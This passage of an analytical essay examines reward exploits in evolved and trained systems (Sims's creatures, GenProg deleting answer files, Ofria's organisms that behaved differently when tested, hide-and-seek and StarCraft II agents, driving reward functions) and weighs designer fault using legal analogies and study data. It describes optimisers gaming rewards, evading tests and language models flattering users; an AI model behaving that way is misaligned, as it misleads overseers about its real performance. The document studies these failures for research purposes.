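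The solution also depended on the simulation ignoring the first few tenths of a second of the test, which let the feet touch the ground while the robot turned over. Sims had removed an exploit by not counting the start of each test, but here a similar rule made the surprising gait possible. It would be hard to predict from a list of such rules which ones will matter.

Team members Kai Olav Ellefsen and Jeff Clune told this story soon after it happened, in the magazine *Laboratory News* in October 2015. Their wording was almost the same as in the later collection. The main text of the original research paper doesn't mention the story.

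### How far to trust the reports

The anecdotes are first-hand, and the older records generally support them. The errors found so far are in details, such as the size of the lens's advantage and the location of the brake. The two accounts of Q*bert disagree even though both date from 2018, so faulty memory is not the only cause of the errors.

A bigger problem is how Lehman and colleagues selected the anecdotes. They asked for surprising stories and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. A designer who foresaw an exploit and prevented it would have had no surprise to report. Sims's rule against circling, for example, is not one of the anecdotes. The collection therefore can't show how often competent designers foresee exploits.

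The contributors also had reasons to emphasise their surprise. Surprise makes a mistake look more excusable, and a striking story was more likely to get them a place on the paper. The organisers wanted to persuade biologists and others that simulated evolution is creative, and more surprising results helped them make that case.

Hindsight bias tends to make people who know an outcome remember having expected it, so a researcher who still remembers being surprised after 20 years was probably surprised at the time. But the haystack case showed that sincere surprise alone does not clear a designer of fault.

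Sims was a leading practitioner in 1994, so his failure to foresee an exploit is some evidence that other competent people might have missed it too. But this is only one case, and finding out what a competent designer would have foreseen would require asking many designers, including those who were not surprised.

### What experienced researchers already knew

Lehman and colleagues also provide evidence against their own plea for leeway. They say the most common source of surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for. They describe such surprises as common knowledge among experienced researchers, who develop better intuitions about what evolution will do. But even experts get comical results when they try a new simulation. This suggests that experience helps people expect some exploit, but helps them much less to predict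 which one.

Even if the danger was common knowledge, a newcomer could have missed it, because according to Lehman and colleagues it was "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". They explain that surprise seemed too subjective for a scientific paper, the exploits usually had nothing to do with the research question, and journals expected authors to describe only the final, successful experiment. Feldt's 1999 article, for example, leaves out the overflow.

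The claim is exaggerated, though, because Sims had published a clear warning in 1994. A newcomer in the 1990s could have found it, but only among many papers that reported nothing but successes. Somebody in an established laboratory would have heard the stories from colleagues. Since 2018, the collection has made it much harder for anyone in the field to claim they didn't know.

Lehman and colleagues advise designers to adopt "an adversarial mindset" by looking for ways to exploit their own choices, even those that seem harmless. They also recommend regularly checking what the evolved solutions do instead of relying on their scores.

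The University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026) describes a student who was evolving soft robots in a simulator and sent the supervisor a graph of the results. The scores rose and then levelled off, as they should in a successful experiment. But the supervisor knew the task was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the robot using a bug in the simulated physics to fly away.

The supervisor did not predict the flying robot, but expected trouble and knew an easy way to look for it. The student had the same graph and apparently saw nothing wrong. If the supervisor's caution is typical of experienced researchers, failing to watch the robot falls below the standard of the field, but failing to predict the bug does not. The supervisor adds that people can easily check robots by watching them, and that the same problem could go unnoticed in tasks that are harder to visualise.

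Looking at a solution helps only if the viewer knows what a sensible one looks like. In another anecdote, Marc Schoenauer and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. They were delighted with the high scores. An expert then said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept the proposed structures, because they were chaotic piles of angular rocks.

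Researchers who expect exploits will also sometimes see one where there is none, which is another reason to check a result before judging it. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for forwarding the correct input signal, and the result seemed to have too few rules to work. The team assumed it was an exploit and tested it on every possible case, but it passed them all. It needed so few rules because it relied on the order in which the software applied them.

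### Predictions recorded in advance

Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, and consider measuring physical signs of surprise while people work. A survey would correct for the bias toward striking stories, especially if it also asked about uneventful projects. But it would measure how surprised designers felt, which doesn't show whether they could have foreseen the result.

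A better method is to record people's predictions before they know the results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes such a test. For each of five topics in language research, such as reasoning and alignment, five researchers saw pairs of research ideas from their own area and predicted which idea in each pair would do better. Three of the 225 answers were discarded because the people who gave them had already read about both ideas.

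The majority of the five experts chose correctly in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what they would have achieved by guessing. The researchers' own AI system got 64.4% right. The result suggests that specialists can find it very hard to predict results in their own field, even ones that might seem obvious afterwards. It doesn't prove that the experts had no foresight, because with so few pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%.

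Spotting a flaw in a reward function is a different task from choosing the better of two ideas. Without knowing how well a system will perform, a designer can still notice that a creature can score by falling over. But researchers could test foresight about exploits in a similar way. Before anyone trained a system, they could show engineers the reward function and a description of the simulator, and ask them to list the exploits they thought likely.

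The researchers would have to decide in advance how specific a correct prediction must be. For Sims's walking test, "the creature may gain speed by falling" should count because it points to a precaution, even though it doesn't mention the somersaults, while "the creature may cheat" is too vague and should not. The researchers would also need to count false alarms, since an engineer who listed every imaginable exploit would predict the real one but be little help in deciding what to fix.

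## Exploits that took one repair, several repairs or none that worked

How easily designers can remove an exploit affects how harshly others judge them. Lehman and colleagues describe five cases, from a flaw that one simple change fixed to a project that its participants abandoned.

### One change to the order of the food

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve small neural networks that could learn new things without forgetting old ones. Each network encountered various food items several times and had to learn which were poisonous from the reward or punishment it received for eating them. The team had already blocked one shortcut by randomly changing which items were poisonous in each generation, so that evolution could not build the answers into the networks.

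The best networks had almost no connections and did not use most of their sensory input. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could be right every time by eating every other item. The team solved the problem by randomising the order.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, describe an experiment that uses the random order. Each day a network meets four items, two nutritious and two poisonous. A lifetime lasts three years, each with a five-day summer and a five-day winter, so the network makes 120 decisions.

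The random order still leaves a weak pattern. After a nutritious item, two of the other three items that day are poisonous. Suppose a network always knew what the last item had been and guessed the opposite. It would be right two thirds of the time, except on the first item of the day, when it would be right half the time:

$$\frac{\tfrac12 + 3\times\tfrac23}{4} = 62.5\%$$

A network that ate everything on the first day of its first summer and first winter, and remembered the results, would make only four mistakes in 120 decisions, a score of about 97%. So the repair worked because learning now scored much higher than the shortcut.

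### A separate repair for each trick

GenProg uses simulated evolution to fix faulty software. The fitness of each candidate fix depends on how many of the user's tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked that the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because a list with no elements counts as sorted.

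In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a candidate's output matched the correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of the way the test was written, it and all the others then got perfect scores. In a third project, the researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time.

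Each of these tricks needs its own repair. Checking that the output contains the same numbers as the input would rule out the empty list, but the answer files would still need protection, and the programs that sleep would still need a limit on elapsed time. Lehman and colleagues report only that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually worked in every case.

*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a set of slides by one of GenProg's creators, gives two more examples. In one, GenProg closed a security hole in a web server by removing the whole feature that contained it, because none of the five tests used that feature. Adding a sixth test produced a good repair. In the other, two pieces of test software interpreted an error code differently, and GenProg passed by making the program crash.

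In his slide about the crashing program, Weimer asks whose "fault" or "responsibility" this would be at a company, and leaves the question open. The people who wrote the original tests had human programmers in mind, and no human programmer would submit a program that always crashes. The designer is whoever decided to use those tests as a fitness function, just as OpenAI became the designer when it used the CoastRunners score as a reward.

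Weimer suggests asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass a given test. Asking these questions takes minutes and doesn't require knowing about a particular trick. They would have exposed the empty list and probably the deliberate crash. They would probably have missed the deleted files, because an empty program leaves the files alone and fails.

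However, no list of questions can be complete. Looking back on GenProg in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that tests describe only part of what a program should do, so someone can always write a program that passes them without doing everything intended. Some shortcuts are harmless. GenProg once fixed a fault in the directory server OpenLDAP by deleting a loop. The deletion restricted certain codes to values up to 127, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 such codes, so in practice the program behaved just as it did with the developers' own fix.

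### A second height measure that also failed

Peter Krcah, who built on Karl Sims's work, tried to evolve creatures that could jump. The first fitness function was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most of the creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still.

Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored nothing. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better than before, and Krcah found out why by watching them. They had a heavy "head" on top of a long pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung into the air.

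When the head of a pole of length $h$ lands, the foot can be almost $h$ above the ground. A 70 cm pole could therefore score roughly 70 cm, ten times as much as a real jump of 7 cm. The new measure used a different part of the body, but taller creatures could still score higher.

In 1994, Sims described creatures that gained speed by falling over. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before the test began, which would probably also have stopped the falling poles in Krcah's 2008 work. Krcah therefore had less excuse for missing the falling poles than Sims had for missing his falling creatures. But Krcah was measuring height, and it isn't obvious that a creature can gain height by falling.

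### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during the test

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Performing certain logical tasks let them copy faster. Ofria wanted to see how the organisms adapt to a high mutation rate when they can't become faster. The system therefore paused after every mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

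Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise. After a period of confusion, Ofria realised that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test never recorded their real speed. (In 2015, Ellefsen and Clune's magazine article told this differently. In that version, the organisms gave wrong answers to the logic problems in the test, and the story ends before any repair.)

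Ofria's first repair gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but speeds still rose because some organisms now performed the tasks only sometimes. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and if it survives, it can still benefit from the task later.

A rough model shows why more testing would not have been enough. Suppose that an organism performs the task with probability $p$ on each occasion and has to pass $n$ separate tests. The chance that it passes them all and then benefits on a given later occasion is

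$$p(1-p)^n$$

This chance is largest when $p = 1/(n+1)$. It is then 25% with one test ($p = 1/2$) and about 3.5% with ten ($p = 1/11$). Extra tests reduce the benefit of acting at random but don't eliminate it.

The second repair worked. Ofria tracked how fast each line of organisms copied itself in the normal environment, which left no separate test for the organisms to recognise. He removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

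### A carbon model that two groups gave up on

William Punch worked with physicists who hoped to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, which the team used as the fitness function. The search found arrangements with very low energy by putting every atom at the same point in space.

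The anecdote doesn't include the model's formula, but a simple example shows how this can happen. If two atoms at distance $r$ contribute an energy of $-1/r$, and nothing pushes them apart at short range, the energy falls without limit as $r$ approaches zero. A physicist would have no reason to apply such a formula to atoms in the same place, so the formula could pass every ordinary check.

The physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics. The other team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists changed the model so that atoms could no longer overlap. The next search produced excellent scores by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

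Nobody knows whether another repair would have worked. The physicists may have concluded that the model was unreliable outside familiar arrangements, the only ones it had been tested on. A search for new structures would keep reaching unfamiliar arrangements.

### Does an easy repair show that the designer was at fault?

The case against the designers is that they were careless. Ellefsen and colleagues had chosen the order of the food themselves, so they had all the information they needed to prevent the problem, and randomising the order took almost no effort.

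The usual reply is that the repair is easy only because the exploit has already shown the designer what to repair. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, includes a clear example. Peter Whidden trained a program to play the video game *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for reaching screens that looked different from any it had seen before. The program left the first building and then stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new images.

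The repair, which Whidden called easy, was to raise the threshold for how different a screen had to be to earn a reward. But first somebody had to notice that the program was stuck, work out where, and see what was moving on the screen. The right threshold also depended on how much the animations changed the picture, so nobody could have chosen it sensibly without knowing about the flowers. Setting it too high might have left real progress unrewarded.

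Researchers who run experiments on people or animals routinely randomise the order in which they present things, because a regular order can give the answer away. They can do this without knowing which pattern a participant might use. Ellefsen and colleagues could likewise have randomised the order of the food without first diagnosing the exploit, so their easy repair counts against them more than Whidden's does.

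An easy repair is therefore evidence of fault only if a careful designer would have made the same change without knowing about the exploit. Such a designer would have checked that a sorted list still contains the original numbers, because that is part of what sorting means, but would not have tracked copying speeds by ancestry without first seeing the exploit.

### What courts make of a later repair

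In American courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence restricts this inference. If somebody takes a measure after an accident that would have made the accident less likely, nobody may use that measure to prove negligence, other blameworthy conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons in its notes. One is that a repair isn't an admission of fault, because people also make repairs after accidents that were nobody's fault. The committee took this point from Baron Bramwell's judgment in Hart v Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway (1869), where a railway company had improved its tracks after an accident. Bramwell refused to conclude that people had been foolish in the past just "because the world gets wiser as it gets older".

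Wadsworth (2000), in *Forma Scientific v. Biosera and the Admissibility of Evidence*, quotes a similar example from Beever v Hanson, an 1892 English case. A place has been unfenced for a hundred years when somebody falls, and the humane owner then puts up a fence. The judge thought it unjust to treat the owner's good feeling as evidence of guilt.

The committee conceded that its first reason would not by itself justify excluding repairs as evidence of fault, since a repair may still be some evidence of it. The committee was more persuaded by its other reason, that people might avoid making safety repairs if courts held the repairs against them.

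People who discuss reward exploits can consider weak evidence, but the concern about incentives applies to them too. Most of what is known about these repairs comes from designers who chose to describe them. If readers treat every one-line repair as an admission of fault, designers will have a reason to stop publishing their repairs.

As an exception to Rule 407, a court may admit evidence of a later repair for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible, if the other side disputes this. In Boeing Airplane Co. v. Brown (1961), an aircraft had crashed because of an allegedly faulty alternator shaft. The court admitted Boeing's later design change as evidence that a safer design had been possible. If Boeing had conceded that point, the evidence could not have been used this way.

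Similarly, the random order shows that Ellefsen and colleagues could have blocked the networks' shortcut, but not that they had reason to suspect it.

Wadsworth also reports disagreement over whether to admit evidence of later repairs in product liability cases, where the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The federal rule has excluded this evidence in such cases since 1997, but of the state courts that had decided the question, 16 admitted it and eight did not. A repair is more relevant when the only question is whether a product was defective, because it may show what was wrong. Similarly, a repaired fitness function is good evidence that the first version contained an error, but much weaker evidence that its designer was to blame.

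### The cost of finding and the cost of fixing

The Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the loss it would be expected to prevent, helps to keep these costs apart. Suppose that a designer thinks a new fitness function has a 30% chance of leading to an exploit, and that an unnoticed exploit would waste 60 hours of work. (All the numbers here are invented.) The expected loss is

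$$0.30 \times 60 = 18 \text{ hours}$$

The designer could spend 40 hours searching the whole setup for hidden patterns such as the alternating food. Even if the search were certain to find any exploit, it would save only 18 hours on average, so a reasonable designer would not do it.

The designer could instead train the system briefly and spend one hour watching its best solutions. If this catches 80% of exploits before they waste any time, it saves

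$$0.80 \times 18 = 14.4 \text{ hours}$$

That is well worth an hour. It leaves an expected loss of 3.6 hours, which makes the 40-hour search even harder to justify. Watching would be worthwhile if the chance of an exploit were above about 2%.

A critic can reach a harsher verdict by putting the wrong number into the formula:

| Calculation | Burden in hours | Expected saving in hours | Apparent verdict |
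|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for hidden patterns | 40 | 18 | Not required |
| Watching the best solutions | 1 | 14.4 | Required |
| Searching, with the exploit treated as certain | 40 | 60 | Required |
| Making a ten-minute repair, with the cost of finding the flaw left out | 0.17 | 18 | Required |

The last two rows are mistakes. One replaces the 30% chance with certainty because the exploit did happen. Ordinary hindsight bias would not be enough to cause this mistake. If a critic thought the chance had been 40%, the search would still save only 24 hours. The critic would have to believe the exploit had been more than two thirds likely.

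The other mistake is to argue from how easy the repair was. This counts only the ten minutes the repair took and leaves out finding the flaw, which the designer had to do first.

On these numbers, designers are at fault for any exploit they miss because they skipped the hour of watching, but not for failing to search for a hidden pattern they missed while watching.

Watching has to mean checking whatever would reveal a problem. Krcah could see the creatures somersault, Ellefsen and colleagues had to look inside their networks to find that hardly anything was connected, and Ofria noticed that copying speed was rising. By this standard they all did fairly well, because they found the exploits through such checks.

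The result also depends on how much damage the exploit would cause. If the damage would be worth 1,000 hours, the expected loss is 300 hours, and watching reduces it to 60. The 40-hour search is then worth doing in addition to watching.

### What a failed repair shows

A failed repair could mean that the problem was harder than it looked. It could also count against the designer, who now knows that the measure can go wrong. Rule 407 allows the second argument because, according to the committee's notes, it covers only measures taken after the harm in question. If Krcah's creatures had injured somebody by somersaulting, a court could have considered the earlier repair, because it came before the somersaults and showed that Krcah knew the height measure could be exploited.

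Ofria's failed repair is better evidence of a hard problem than Krcah's, because the new exploit had a different cause from the old one. Krcah's tower and somersaulting pole both scored well because they were tall, and a designer who had identified that cause could have asked what else a tall body might do. Ofria's organisms first recognised fixed inputs and later acted at random, and finding one method would not have suggested the other.

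Dharna and colleagues describe a mixed case in which researchers trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with no edges. The hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added walls around the space and, presumably in case those failed, a penalty for any player who went outside. Later the hiders learned to push ramps out through a corner of the new walls so that the seekers could not climb over the hiders' shelter. The researchers had taken more care than a single repair required, but they had planned for players leaving the space, not objects.

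The order of events can also be unclear. Dharna and colleagues say that programs playing the game *StarCraft II* found a new exploit after researchers repaired an old one. In the old exploit, the programs let enemy shields recover so they could earn points for damaging them again. In the new one, they left the area they controlled, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. But Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, places the second exploit in "the first experiments", which had no extra rewards for damage. The two exploits may have come from different versions of the reward. If so, neither followed a failed repair of the other.

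Repairs seem to fail often when something actively looks for loopholes. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an automated attacker retested marking schemes for language models after a first repair and found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) suggests one reason: many repairs change the wording that an exploit relied on but not its mechanism.

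A designer whose first repair has failed should therefore expect more trouble. If the chance of another exploit is 70%, the expected loss in the invented example rises to 42 hours, and a 40-hour search looks worthwhile. But an hour of watching would still cut that loss by 80%, to 8.4 hours. The first failure is mainly a reason to look again after every repair. Krcah did so, which is the best argument against blaming Krcah for the second exploit.

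### Are such flaws fixed before they matter?

Nobody was hurt in any of these cases, and the researchers found the exploits themselves. This fits the argument of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that organisations give a new system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. On this view, a system that takes its instructions too literally should fail early, and its makers would then repair it.

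In the video game NERO, players trained simulated robots and put up walls for them to walk around. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in the game's software. The developers fixed the bug, and the version they released in 2005 did not have the problem.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that safety concerns will delay the use of AI, perhaps for decades. It argues that people will be less cautious than that. Le Goues and colleagues, who created GenProg, have seen some evidence of declining caution. They say software developers used to reject tools that raised false alarms, but the developers they have talked to recently seem more willing to accept slightly incorrect suggestions from chatbots and correct them. This evidence comes from informal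 conversations, and a developer who corrects a suggestion is still checking it.

There is also direct evidence that some flaws survive until people use a system. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that exploit flaws in their instructions after training, and lists flattery of users as a well-documented example. The tests used to evaluate AI agents may also be unsound. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) examined published agent benchmarks and found that one round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but that the design of some benchmarks left them open to new ones.

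Ofria's organisms are the hardest case to reconcile with the view that testing beforehand catches the problem. They went through a test before entering the main environment, and the ones that passed were those that behaved differently during the test. Ofria discovered this only because he kept measuring how fast the organisms copied themselves after they had passed.

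## What thirty practitioners and nineteen driving papers got wrong

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how often competent people write a faulty reward function, which collections of exploits can't show. They gave the same small task to 30 people trained in reinforcement learning and checked every reward function they submitted, good or bad. On the hardest version of the task, only 14 of the 30 got it right.

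### A grid with food and water

The task takes place on a grid of squares, with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, a simulated creature can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is for the creature to be hungry on as few steps as possible.

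Participants wrote a reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of the creature being hungry or not and thirsty or not. One easy-to-find correct answer was to give 1 point for every step on which the creature wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available learning algorithms could learn from that, but all but one participant added something to help the creature, such as points for not being thirsty.

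In an hour-long session, each participant also chose the learning algorithm and its settings, trained the creature at least three times, and submitted their best combination. Their reward function was supposed to work wherever the food and water were. Booth and colleagues called it valid for a layout if the best behaviour under it avoided hunger just as well as the best behaviour under the simple correct answer. In the easiest layout, with the food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions (83%) were valid. With the food and water in opposite corners, 14 (47%) were.

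Of the thirty participants, 17 were PhD students, five were research master's students, seven were bachelor's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Passing one course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify as an expert. The participants may have done worse than engineers who design reward functions for a living, and they had only an hour. But those engineers face tasks that need far more than four numbers.

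### How a sensible ranking rewards endless drinking

Participant P25 chose these numbers:

| State of the creature | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

This ranking of the four states is reasonable, because it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, it is worst to be both, and a thirsty creature can't eat. But Booth and colleagues report that the behaviour that earns the most reward under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink for ever.

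A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller of the two grids they used. The creature sets off and is lucky enough not to become thirsty on the way, which has a probability of about 39%. It earns 0.3 points on each of the nine steps. It then eats until it becomes thirsty, which takes ten steps on average, nine of them worth 1 point and the last worth −0.35. Now it can't eat, so it walks nine steps back, hungry and thirsty, and loses a point on each. The whole trip earns

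$$9(0.3) + \left[9(1) - 0.35\right] - 9(1) = 2.35$$

The trip to the food takes 28 steps. If drinking keeps thirst away, a creature that stays at the water for those 28 steps earns $28 \times 0.3 = 8.4$, which is more than it would earn from even a lucky trip.

The next table repeats the calculation for other cases. Participant P23 chose −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the same four states.

| Reward function | Food 3 steps away: lucky trip | Food 3 steps away: drinking | Food 9 steps away: lucky trip | Food 9 steps away: drinking |
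|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point when not hungry | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| P23 | 10.85 | 8 | 13.55 | 14 |
| P25 | 6.55 | 4.8 | 2.35 | 8.4 |

Trips on which the creature becomes thirsty early make eating less attractive than the table suggests. With P25's numbers, these trips remove most of the advantage of eating, even when the food is three steps away.

P23's reward function was valid when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but not when they were in opposite corners. P23 had described the danger, saying that the creature would "rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", but still gave it half a point for being hungry at the water. Knowing about this kind of flaw was not enough, because the result depended on the exact reward values and the distance between the food and water, much as the boat's loop in CoastRunners depended on how quickly the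 targets reappeared.

Participants spoke aloud as they worked, so Booth and colleagues could study how they chose their numbers. Most of them (83%) ranked the states by how good each one seemed. Only about 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Training maximises the total, so a mildly good state that lasts can beat a very good state if reaching the better one loses too much reward. Booth and colleagues consider this oversight the main cause of the invalid reward functions.

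Trial runs didn't reliably correct the mistakes. Participants tried about four reward functions each. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, 15 had passed over a version that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One of P20's early versions kept the creature fed for about 138,000 steps of training with such an algorithm, compared with about 1,000 for P20's final version. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well the creature learned from them. When they changed how heavily the algorithm discounted later rewards, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one. A single trial run therefore tests only one combination of reward function and algorithm.

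### Crashing or staying parked

Bradley Knox, who worked on the grid study, had earlier led a review of published reward functions for self-driving cars, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers, most from leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals, and studied ten in detail.

One of their tests compares the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost everybody would prefer the parked car, so it should get the higher total. The test could be applied to nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the higher total to the car that crashed.

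The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, provides an example. Its reward function gave 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It took away 0.00002 points for total collision damage, and up to 2 points each for being on the pavement and in the opposite lane. Suppose that the destination is 1 km away and that the car crashes after 500 metres at 60 km/h, completely wrecked and entirely in the wrong lane. Its total is

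$$500 + 0.05(60) - 0.00002(1) - 2(1) \approx 501$$

A parked car gets 0 points, and a car that arrives safely gets 1,003. The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The direct penalties for a crash total about 4 points at most, so almost any crash more than four metres from the start scores higher than staying parked.

The designers have a reasonable defence. A safe arrival still earned twice as much as the crash, so a program that could drive well would score higher by doing so. A heavy penalty for crashing might also teach an unskilled program never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, and suggest either starting with a program that already drives fairly well or keeping the penalty small at first and raising it to its proper size as the program improves.

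The two reward functions that passed this test accepted far too much risk. One was for crossing an intersection. It took away 0.01 points for every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision, and it gave 1 point for getting across. A four-second crossing therefore earns 0.8 points, waiting until the 20-second time limit earns −1, and crashing halfway earns −10.1. The order is right. To find how much risk the numbers allow, let $p$ be the probability of a safe crossing at which driving and waiting are equally good:

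$$0.8p - 10.1(1-p) = -1, \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.83$$

A program that crashed on one crossing in seven would still score better than one that refused to drive.

Knox and colleagues converted such results into kilometres per crash and found that none of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest allowed a crash about once per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the rate they estimated for drunk teenagers. That estimate is rough, and the comparison is harsh on the strictest paper, because its test drives were only about 40 metres long and always included an intersection or a curve, while a kilometre of ordinary road has long stretches where little can go wrong. Even after correcting for such differences, a crash on one crossing in seven would be unacceptable.

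One of the seven papers that failed the crash test was about a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be held to the safety standards of real roads. Without that paper, six of eight failed.

They also say they "do not seek to condemn the past efforts" they review, which they call excellent in many respects. They object to the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because these "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent" for correctly optimising a flawed measure. (The same objection applies to "exploit".) They say that the reward functions contain errors, but they don't say that the designers were careless.

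### Checks that a designer can make before training

Comparing a crash with a parked car is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues recommend. A designer can do six of them using only the written description of the task.

| Check | Question for the designer | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Are there rewards for apparent progress, without a good argument that they are safe? | Before training |
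| Order of preference | Does a clearly worse outcome earn more than a better one? | Before training |
| Tolerance of risk | How likely could a disaster be before doing nothing earned more? | Before training |
| Loopholes | Has the system learned something undesirable that raises its reward? | After training |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward function leave out something that matters? | Before training |
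| Redundant attributes | Does it count the same outcome twice? | Before training |
| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward function until the system performed well? | Once test runs have begun |
| Incomplete description | Has the designer written down the reward, the time step, the discounting and what ends a run? | Before training |

Failing any of the first four checks means the reward function has a problem, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

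To search for loopholes, the designer starts with something odd that the trained system does and estimates the reward for that behaviour with and without the odd part. If the odd version earns more, there is probably a loophole. The arithmetic is the same as for the crash and the parked car, but the designer no longer has to think of the bad outcome, which was the hard part with the boat in the lagoon.

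Success, failure and doing nothing are good outcomes to score first for almost any task. For example, scoring a creature that did nothing would have exposed the falling poles of 1994.

Few of the driving papers show signs of such checks. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 used reward shaping. They studied eight of those 13 in detail, and none of the eight separated the extra rewards from the real aim or discussed whether they were safe, although the theorem on safe shaping dated from 1999. All eight research teams that described how they designed their reward function said they used trial and error.

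Passing the checks doesn't guarantee a good reward function. Knox and colleagues tried to write a reward term for progress, starting with the share of the route the car had covered. Under that rule, a taxi that always stops halfway scores as well as one that completes half its trips and declines the rest. They would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes, but they found no easy formula for how much a passenger gains from being dropped off at a given place.

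Checks in advance can also be cheap when they need a computer. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a search for programming tasks whose tests accept a wrong solution. An AI attacker writes candidate solutions that pass the tests, and further checks show whether those solutions behave differently from the correct one. On one widely used set of tasks, the search cost $14.36 in AI model fees.

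### When most competent people make the same mistake

These results support two opposite conclusions about fault. Negligence law compares a designer with an ordinarily competent practitioner. If 16 of 30 trained people get four numbers wrong, and reviewers at leading conferences accept reward functions that rank crashing above staying parked, a designer who makes such a mistake meets that standard.

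But the normal standard may be too low, as a court found in a case about tugs that went to sea without radios. The calculations above take a few minutes, and no one would dispute the intended outcome of each. Better practice was also achievable, since nearly half of the participants wrote a reward function that worked in every layout, and two of the driving papers ranked crashing as worse than staying parked.

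Hindsight may make the driving test look slightly easier than it was, but a crash and a parked car must be among the first outcomes anyone would list for a self-driving car.

A designer in 2018 could fairly point out that similar reward functions were passing peer review. That defense was weaker by 2021, when a list of simple checks was available. It would not excuse someone who used the same numbers, unchecked, to train a car for public roads.

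### Flaws that a careful test can miss

A flawed reward function can pass a trial run if the system isn't yet good enough to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine deliberately flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing a video game. They varied the size of the neural network that learned each task.

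In one traffic task, the program controlled cars joining a busy highway. The aim was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge.

Invented numbers show how this pays. Suppose that there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second, and the average is

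$$\frac{20 \times 30 + 0}{21} \approx 28.6$$

The average speed goes up, but one driver never reaches their destination. A designer who tested only a small network would have seen cars merging properly and had no reason to worry. Unlike in the boat case, a calculation in advance would have been more useful than a trial run.

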